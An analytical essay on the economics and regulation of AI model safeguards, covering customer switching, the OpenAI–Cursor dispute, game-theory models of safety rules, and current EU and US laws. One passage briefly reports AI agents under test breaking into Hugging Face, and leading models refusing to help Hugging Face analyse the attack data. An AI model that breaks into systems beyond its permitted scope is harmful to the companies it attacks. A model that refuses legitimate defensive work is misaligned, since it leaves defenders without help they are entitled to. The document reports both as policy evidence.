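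Customers bought Astra despite its limits. TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* reports that Astra accounted for a third of spending on OpenAI's models through Vercel's router two days after the router added it, even though it cost twice as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol. It might have sold even better without the limits, but a developer can evidently withhold a few dangerous abilities and sell the rest at a high price, which makes this one of the cheaper ways to protect third parties.

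The protection may not last long. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months. If the same gap applies to cyber skills, Astra's limits give defenders roughly that long to prepare before attackers can download a comparable model.

### Do safeguards drive customers away?

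Strict terms are risky for a developer whose customers can leave easily. Switching models on Vercel's router is "a one-line change", according to the company's own report, *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026).

TechCentral.ie reports that open-weight models processed 56% of the tokens on that router in August 2026, up from 13% in April. They accounted for only 14% of the spending, because closed models cost nearly eight times as much per token on average. Anthropic alone received 64% of the spending.

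These shares can change without any customer leaving. In July, total use of the router grew by 59%. Vercel reports that Anthropic's share of tokens fell by two points that month, to 29.8%, but customers still used about 50% more Anthropic tokens. Google's share fell from 24% to 10.7%, so its volume dropped by almost 30%.

Anthropic's position has weakened since then. Open-weight models reached 71% of tokens and about 23% of spending in September, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*. Clubic's *IA : les nouveaux modèles deviennent obsolètes en seulement six semaines, selon Vercel* cites Vercel's November report, which put Anthropic's share of spending at about 32%, down from 64% in December. Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20% in September, but that explains little of the fall. If it had cut every price by 20% and sold the same number of tokens, its share would still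 have been about 59%.

Of the teams that changed models, six in ten also changed developer, Clubic adds, though a router's customers are probably less loyal than most.

Most of the evidence on why customers switch points to price. Vercel finds that buyers decide what kind of model a task needs, then choose by price among the models that qualify. Tunguz, in *Three forces are reshaping the AI cost structure*, quotes the AI company Lindy, which moved all its traffic from Anthropic to DeepSeek to save "millions". Ramp Economics Lab's *Cracks in the AI thesis*, based on American companies' spending records, attributes the slow uptake of Claude Fable 5 to price. The model made up only 6% of the Anthropic tokens that businesses bought in its first month.

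In August, nine in ten of the teams using Fable 5 on Vercel's router reduced their use of it. Price or safeguards could explain this, because Fable 5 was Anthropic's most expensive model and also had strict safeguards. But the most common replacement was Opus 5, another Anthropic model at about half the price. If those teams had mainly wanted to escape Anthropic's safeguards, we would expect more of them to have switched to another developer's models.

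Many businesses that try open-weight models keep their existing suppliers. Ramp Economics Lab's *4 charts on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) reports that 5.8% of the AI-buying businesses in Ramp's data paid for platforms that offer such models in June 2026, and that 96.4% of that group also paid OpenAI or Anthropic.

The clearest case of safeguards, rather than price, driving a switch came in July 2026, after AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When Hugging Face tried to analyse data from the attack, leading American models refused because they couldn't tell a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, according to CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*. OpenAI then admitted Hugging Face to its programme for vetted defenders. Earlier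 vetting might have prevented the switch.

Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026) also reports that some security researchers are abandoning American models for open ones because of the restrictions. In *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini give safeguards as one reason their security company, Hacktron, tests open-weight models. They object most to hidden safeguards, which make a model worse at a task without the customer knowing why. They found that open-weight models were still slightly behind the best closed ones at finding flaws.

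Developers therefore do lose some business because of safeguards, at least in cybersecurity. But security researchers ask unusual questions, and a hospital may welcome restrictions that those researchers hate. There is little evidence that safeguards caused much of the broader move to open-weight models.

Even a small loss of customers can make a safeguard unprofitable. Suppose a stricter filter drives away customers who pay $1 million a year. If serving them costs 15 cents per dollar of revenue, the developer loses $850,000 in profit. If the filter prevents $3 million of scams, society probably gains far more than it loses, but a developer that bears none of the scam losses has no financial reason to use it. If four in five of the scammers move to another model, the filter prevents only $600,000 of harm. That is less than the developer's lost profit, so even a developer that cares about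 every victim might hesitate to use the filter.

Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its safety measures could slow its progress compared with rivals that don't adopt them, according to Yeni Şafak.

### Selling finished products

A developer can avoid some of these problems by selling its own finished product. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex write and edit software, and both compete with tools other firms have built on the same models.

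Direct contact with users makes some safeguards less disruptive. If monitoring detects that Astra may be doing something unauthorised in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI can ask the user to review the action before the work continues. When another firm's product uses Astra through the API, the task stops, according to OpenAI. A developer can also investigate its own users more easily, as Anthropic did when it caught the state-sponsored group using Claude Code.

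A developer that sells its own product also keeps more of the reward. Suppose a customer pays $100 a month for a coding tool, and the firm that makes the tool passes $40 of it to the developer. In the earlier example, where spending *x* million dollars on safety training adds 20√*x* million dollars to sales, a developer that receives 40% of those sales would spend $16 million on safety. If it sold the same amount through its own tool, it would spend $100 million.

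But the developer is now competing with its customers. If a new safety feature helps the downstream firm win a customer from the developer's own tool, the developer gains $40 in token sales and loses a $100 subscription, so it has a reason to keep its best product safeguards to itself. The downstream firm may not want to send incident reports or data about its users to a competitor. Both problems are predictions from the firms' incentives, and nobody has shown how large they are in practice.

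Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* suggests developers might go further and stop selling access to their best models. A company far ahead of its rivals can charge a high price for access, but one with a narrow lead may earn more by using its best model to build products that nobody else can match. The article says this would probably destroy the developer's API revenue. Altman has rejected the idea, saying he wants to put the technology "in everyone's hands".

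A developer could present such a move as a safety measure, but a restriction that affects only a competitor deserves more suspicion than one that also applies to the developer's own products. Astra's safeguards, for example, can interrupt OpenAI's own users in ChatGPT and Codex. This disadvantages OpenAI, which makes a safety motive more believable.

### OpenAI and Cursor

Cursor is a popular coding tool that offers models from several developers. In August 2026, SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor's parent company. SpaceX was already training a model with Cursor and wanted a coding product to compete with Claude Code and Codex, according to Fortune (2026).

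Two weeks after the purchase, OpenAI gave notice that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models and proposed 12 November as the shutoff date. It also refused to supply future models, including Astra. Their contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel if Cursor changed owners.

OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms, because other companies owned by Elon Musk had broken them. It added that Astra gave it "a new level of accountability" for how customers use its models. This is partly a safety argument, because a developer needs to trust the firms that distribute a dangerous model. But OpenAI's notice cited only broken contracts and didn't mention any harm caused by Cursor or its users.

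OpenAI also gave Cursor about eleven weeks' notice, the longest the contract allowed. That was considerate to programmers, but a company that thought the existing arrangement was dangerous would probably have acted faster. Programmers could also keep using OpenAI's models in Cursor by connecting their own OpenAI accounts or going through Azure or Bedrock, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. So the decision did little to limit what users could do with the models.

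OpenAI had an obvious commercial reason to act. IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) says the withdrawal uses model access as "a competitive instrument" that strengthens Codex. OpenAI's stated reason may still be true, since the company could have both distrusted SpaceX and wanted to beat it. But the decision is much better evidence that a developer can pressure a downstream firm than that it will do so for safety reasons.

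The pressure was fairly weak in this case. Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, said that OpenAI's models served only about 5% of the tool's traffic. A product that depended entirely on one developer would have far more to lose, at least until its programmers connected it to another model. OpenAI could gain from the programmers who connected their own accounts, because it would bill them directly and see each account separately.

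## Should safety rules bind the developer, the downstream firm or both?

A developer that could cut off a careless customer may choose not to, because it would lose revenue. A legal minimum safety standard doesn't depend on that choice, but lawmakers have to decide which firms it should bind. If they bind only one firm in the chain, the other may change its safety spending in response.

### How a weak rule can backfire

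Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, built a model of this response, and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the work in 2026. It extends *Fine-Tuning Games*, in which a developer and a specialist firm improve the same product in turn. The game has four steps:

1. The regulator announces a minimum safety level for the developer, the downstream firm or both.
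2. The developer decides how much performance and safety to build into its model.
3. The downstream firm adds more of either and sells the product.
4. The two firms divide the revenue in fixed proportions.

Either firm can drop out, in which case neither earns anything.

The paper's main example uses abstract units, but we can convert it to dollars. Suppose a developer supplies a model to a company that makes an app for summarising doctors' notes. Each point of safety or performance adds $10,000 to sales, which the firms split equally. If the developer supplies p₀ points of performance and s₀ of safety, and the finished app has p₁ and s₁, the profits are

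Developer: 5,000(p₁ + s₁) − 100(p₀² + s₀²)

App maker: 5,000(p₁ + s₁) − 100((p₁ − p₀)² + (s₁ − s₀)²)

Because costs rise with the square of the points added, each extra point costs a firm more than the one before. A firm's 25th point of safety costs $4,900 and its 26th costs $5,100, while each point earns the firm $5,000. Without a rule, each firm therefore adds 25 points of safety and 25 of performance. The app ends up with 50 of each, and each firm makes a profit of $375,000.

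Now suppose a new law requires the app maker, but not the developer, to sell an app with at least 40 points of safety. The app already has 50, so the law looks harmless. But the developer now has two options:

- **Supply 25 points of safety, as before.** The app maker adds another 25. The developer gets $250,000 from the app's safety and spends $62,500 on it, which leaves $187,500.
- **Supply no safety.** The app maker has to add all 40 points itself. The developer gets $200,000 and spends nothing.

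The developer earns more by supplying no safety, because the law guarantees that the app maker will supply it instead. The app's safety therefore falls from 50 to 40. Without the law, supplying none would have been less profitable for the developer, since the app maker would have added only its usual 25 points and the developer would have earned just $125,000 from safety.

In this example, any minimum between 37.5 and 50 points makes the app less safe than it would be with no rule. Below 37.5, the developer does better by carrying on as before. Above 50, the app is safer than with no rule, but the app maker does all the safety work. Above 75, the app maker would drop out unless the developer contributed more.

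A rule is "weak" in this model if it requires no more safety than the firms would have provided anyway. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares such a rule to a law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but places no requirements on their suppliers, who may then relax their own checks.

### When a rule on both firms helps both

The next table applies the same formulas to five possible rules.

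| Rule | Developer's safety points | App maker's safety points | Final safety | Developer's profit | App maker's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 25 | 50 | $375,000 | $375,000 |
| App maker must reach 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 | $387,500 | $227,500 |
| App maker must reach 70 | 0 | 70 | 70 | $537,500 | $47,500 |
| Developer must supply 50 | 50 | 25 | 75 | $312,500 | $500,000 |
| Developer must supply 50 and app maker must reach 100 | 50 | 50 | 100 | $437,500 | $437,500 |

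A strict rule on the downstream firm alone improves safety, but the developer collects half of the extra revenue and pays none of the cost. A rule on the developer alone has the opposite effect on profits and, in this model, never makes the product less safe.

Under the last rule, both firms earn more than they would without regulation. Each spends $187,500 more on safety and receives $250,000 more in revenue. They can't reach this outcome by exchanging promises, because the app maker moves last. Once the developer has supplied its 50 points, the app maker makes $437,500 if it keeps its promise to add 50 and $500,000 if it adds only 25. The developer expects this and goes back to supplying 25. A law that binds both firms removes the option of adding less. A private contract might do the same if each firm could check the other's work.

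A low minimum for the developer isn't enough. If the developer had to supply 20 points, for instance, a minimum of 46 for the app maker would still backfire. In this example, the risk goes away only if the developer has to supply at least the 25 points it would have chosen voluntarily.

### How widely the result holds

Laufer and colleagues solved this example for 105,651 pairs of safety minimums, one minimum for each firm. Some pairs raised both firms' profits. Others, fewer than 1% by the model's formulas, made the product less safe than it would be with no rule. That percentage depends on how many very strict rules the simulation includes, so it doesn't estimate how often real laws would backfire.

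The firms might avoid the problem by negotiating a different division of revenue once they know the rule. To test this, the researchers ran another 49,686 games with different revenue shares. They let the firms choose the share that maximised either their total profit, the product of their profits or the smaller of their two profits. Some rules backfired under all three methods of choosing the share.

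They also proved a more general result for quadratic costs, which, as in the example, rise with the square of the work done. If both firms would invest in both safety and performance without a rule, and work on one quality doesn't make the other too much more expensive, there is always some minimum safety level for the downstream firm that will backfire. The published preprint places that minimum just below the developer's safety level, but the example works only if it is just below the final safety level, so this is probably a misprint.

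The proof that both firms can gain also requires that safety work not greatly reduce the cost of performance work, or vice versa. If it did, the market might already reward firms for doing both.

These results show that the effect is possible under many combinations of costs, but not how large it would be in practice. The main analysis has a single downstream firm with no competitors. Laufer writes that the model doesn't measure the effect of any existing law.

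### Why Tsoy reaches a different answer

Tsoy finds that a minimum safety standard for downstream firms never reduces the developer's safety investment or the final safety level. In that model, the firms negotiate the developer's fee after the developer has done its share of the training.

In the example with ten travel agencies and subscription fees, the developer supplies 6.25 units of safety data and each agency buys enough to bring its total to 10. A legal minimum of 8 changes nothing, because the agencies would reach 10 even if the developer supplied less. If the minimum is 12, each agency buys two more units and the developer still supplies 6.25. The extra data cost each agency $20,000 and reduce its accident costs by about $16,700. The developer lowers its fee, so it and the agency share the $3,300 loss.

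A rule on downstream firms can make the developer do more. In a market with 50 agencies, the developer does all the safety work and reaches a final safety level of 6.9. If the law required the agencies to meet a minimum of 10, the developer would increase its own data from 47 units to 100, because the agencies would pay it to do the extra work once for everyone rather than each do it themselves.

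A required safety level could matter a great deal for third parties, because it would give the developer a commercial reason to protect people who aren't its customers. When the ten agencies bore only 1% of the harm from scams, the final safety level against scams was about 1.4. If the law required a level of 5, the developer would increase its own data from about 1.8 units to 6.25, and the agencies would make up the rest.

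A minimum on the developer, by contrast, would raise the final safety level only if it exceeded 100 units. If the developer had to supply 25 units instead of 6.25, the ten agencies would cut their own work and the final level would stay at 10. The agencies would be $125,000 better off because less work would be duplicated, but the developer would be $62,500 worse off.

Governments could also use fines or subsidies. If fines doubled the accident costs that training can prevent, the agencies' target would rise from 10 to about 14. If the government paid half the developer's data costs, the developer would choose 25 units voluntarily, and the subsidy would cost taxpayers $120,000. Tsoy warns that strict minimums and high fines reduce profits, so firms may stop using the model or the developer may leave the market. All these results assume that the regulator can enforce its rules perfectly.

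### Who pays for the extra work?

Tsoy attributes the disagreement to the model by Laufer and colleagues, which uses stylised costs and leaves out downstream competition and detailed bargaining. The crucial difference seems to be how the developer is paid. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, the developer gets a fixed share of revenue, so it bears none of the downstream firm's extra safety costs. In Tsoy's model, those costs reduce the value of the deal and therefore the developer's fee.

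We can check this by changing only the payment in the doctors' notes example. Suppose the app maker keeps all the sales revenue and pays the developer a fixed fee, which the firms negotiate after the developer has built the model. The fee is half of what the deal is worth after the app maker has paid for its own work. Without a rule, the developer still supplies 25 points of safety, but the app maker now adds 50, because it receives the full $10,000 for each point.

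A legal minimum of 70 points is weak because the app already has 75. If the developer supplied no safety, the app maker's safety costs would rise from $250,000 to $490,000 and the fee would fall. The developer would then earn $105,000 from safety, compared with $187,500 if it supplied its usual 25 points. It therefore keeps supplying 25 points, and the rule doesn't backfire. The cost curves are unchanged and there is still only one downstream firm, so the change in payment alone stops the rule from backfiring.

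A small wrapper firm usually pays a list price, which doesn't fall when a new law raises the firm's costs. This is closer to the case Laufer and colleagues describe, although the developer may lose the customer if those costs become too high. A large partner that negotiates its own contract is closer to the agencies Tsoy describes.

There are two further reasons to doubt that weak rules often backfire. A developer sells the same model to many customers, so if it cuts safety training because hospitals must do more, it may lose customers that have no such duty. The risk of backfiring is probably greatest for features that only the regulated firms need. Laufer and colleagues also point out that a rule can't backfire if the firms would provide no safety without it. This is nearly true of features that protect only third parties, which are also the features that most need a rule.

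To find out which theoretical model is more accurate, researchers could study how a developer's safety work changes after a law binds only its customers. Since January 2026, for example, California's SB 243 has required operators of companion chatbots to prepare for users who express suicidal thoughts. Researchers could ask models released before and after that date the same crisis questions, through the API and without an operator's instructions. If the law had backfired, we would expect the newer models to handle these questions worse, relative to behaviour the law doesn't cover.

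Such a test would be hard to interpret, because developers also changed their models in response to lawsuits and public criticism. Contracts would provide more direct evidence. If a developer charges a customer less when the customer's legal safety costs rise, the developer is sharing those costs and has less reason to leave safety work to others.

### The case for and against regulating downstream firms

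Williams and colleagues ask whether governments should directly regulate firms that modify a model, for example by fine-tuning it. They leave out firms that use a model unchanged.

The main argument for binding downstream firms directly is that they can undo what the law required of the developer. If only the developer has legal duties, a regulator may be unable to act against a company that removes a model's safeguards. A developer could also set up a subsidiary to do training that the law forbids the developer to do.

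Modifying a model can make it more capable as well as less safe. Williams and colleagues cite research in which most of the techniques studied improved benchmark results more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Even a simple duty to register such changes would help regulators see who is making them.

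The main argument against binding downstream firms directly is that there are so many of them. Hugging Face hosted over 900,000 models when the paper was written, many of them apparently modified versions of others. Checking them all would be expensive, and compliance costs fall hardest on small companies. A $50,000 safety assessment would take 0.005% of the revenue of a company that earns $1 billion, but 10% of the revenue of a start-up that earns $500,000. Some small firms might leave the market, and others might ignore the rules because they don't expect anyone to check.

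Many downstream firms would also struggle to comply. A clinic that fine-tunes a model through an API can't inspect the model's parameters and may not know how the developer built its safeguards. Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verified cases of harm from modified models, though investigators often can't tell whether someone modified the model involved.

Governments could instead require developers to manage the risk by checking who their customers are, monitoring fine-tuning and allowing a safety margin for later changes. Most of these measures would be impractical for open-weight models. Developers might also respond by banning useful modifications or storing more of their customers' data.

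Williams and colleagues recommend starting with voluntary guidance for everyone and legal duties for developers, who would have to consider how others might modify their models. If modified models still cause enough harm, governments could add duties for a small group of downstream firms. This order also avoids the problem Laufer and colleagues identify, because a rule on the developer alone doesn't backfire in their theoretical model.

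The proposed test for downstream duties would apply only to firms that modify a model the law already covers. Such a firm would have duties if it knowingly made a significant change to the safeguards, or had other reasons to think its changes might create unacceptable risks. Those reasons could include a warning from the developer or a large improvement in the model's dangerous abilities. The firm would then have to register and show that it had kept the risk acceptable.

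This test is aimed at firms that knowingly weaken a model's safeguards. A clinic that weakened them by accident would probably have no duties. It would avoid the cost of compliance, but nobody would have to check whether the safeguards still worked.

### Whom the law binds now

*Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) counts more than 1,200 AI bills in American states in 2025, almost 150 of which became law. The table covers some of the most relevant duties in the EU, California and New York.

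| Law | Whom it binds | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Developers of general-purpose models | Document the model, inform downstream firms, respect copyright and summarise the training data | Applies to new models since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity | Applies since August 2025 |
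| EU AI Act, Article 25 | Firms that rebrand or substantially modify a high-risk system, or turn another system into one | Take on the duties of a high-risk system's provider | Starts in December 2027 for most high-risk uses and August 2028 for regulated products |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, with more duties for those with over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish reports on new models and report critical safety incidents; large developers must also publish a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
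| California's SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | Disclose that the chatbot is AI, plan for suicidal users and give known minors extra protection | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Publish a safety framework and report safety incidents | Starts on 1 January 2027 |

The Hoover Institution (2026) lists the RAISE Act among laws that have already taken effect, but its duties don't begin until January.

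The state laws may not last. In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order that sought to override state AI regulation, and in March 2026 his administration sent Congress a legislative framework, according to the Hoover Institution. In September, senators were drafting a bill that would require frontier developers to design their products to minimise catastrophic risks, according to AI Central's *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?*. Congress apparently hadn't acted by late November, when Rubenstein (2026) argued in *The Myth of Inevitability* that states have a moral duty to protect their citizens unless Congress acts.

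AI Central also reports that California's governor signed two bills in September creating the first state framework for independent AI audits. The newsletter argues that large developers can absorb the cost of such requirements more easily than smaller ones. Williams and colleagues have a similar worry about small downstream firms.

### Where the laws leave room for free-riding

SB 243 comes closest to the kind of downstream rule that Laufer and colleagues warn about. A developer could train its model less on how to respond to suicidal users because the chatbot's operator has to plan for them. But a developer whose own chatbot counts as a companion has the same duties. If it uses the same model in its own app and supplies it to other firms, it has less reason to cut that training. Judging by Tsoy's model, operators might even pay for an AI model that makes compliance easier.

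The EU appears to bind both the developer and the downstream firm, but often for different kinds of harm. Article 55 concerns large-scale risks from the most capable models, while Article 25 concerns particular uses, such as some medical ones. If a firm turns a general-purpose model into a medical device that recommends doses, the firm will have to meet the standards for high-risk systems from August 2028. The developer has no matching duty to make its model good at medicine, so for medical performance the law works like a rule on the downstream firm alone.

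Article 53 of the EU AI Act helps a little, because it entitles downstream firms to information about the model's abilities and limits. A firm that knows a model's weaknesses can test for them more cheaply. But the article doesn't require the developer to fix them.

Binding developers, as SB 53 and the RAISE Act do, doesn't reduce safety in either model. But both models assume that the law sets a minimum level of safety, while these laws mainly require developers to publish their plans and report incidents. A developer could comply while setting itself modest goals. The laws also focus on catastrophic harm, so they give little help to the pensioner who loses her savings to a scam.

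A downstream firm that weakens a model's safeguards would often escape the rules for developers. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a firm that modifies a general-purpose model generally takes on the developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Fine-tuning that removes a safeguard would rarely use that much.

Incident reporting has a similar gap. Article 55 requires developers to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". LawAI warns in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that the scope of this duty depends on how regulators interpret one definition. The developer also can't report an incident it doesn't know about, and a toy maker that discovers a fault may have no duty to tell the developer unless its toy counts as a high-risk system.

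None of the duties in the table applies to a cloud marketplace or router merely because it passes on someone else's model. If these intermediaries have no duty to look for misuse, they can leave that work to the developer, which may not be able to see who is behind a request. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) recommends constraints across the wider AI ecosystem, and Williams and colleagues suggest studying whether model hubs and hosting providers need their own rules.
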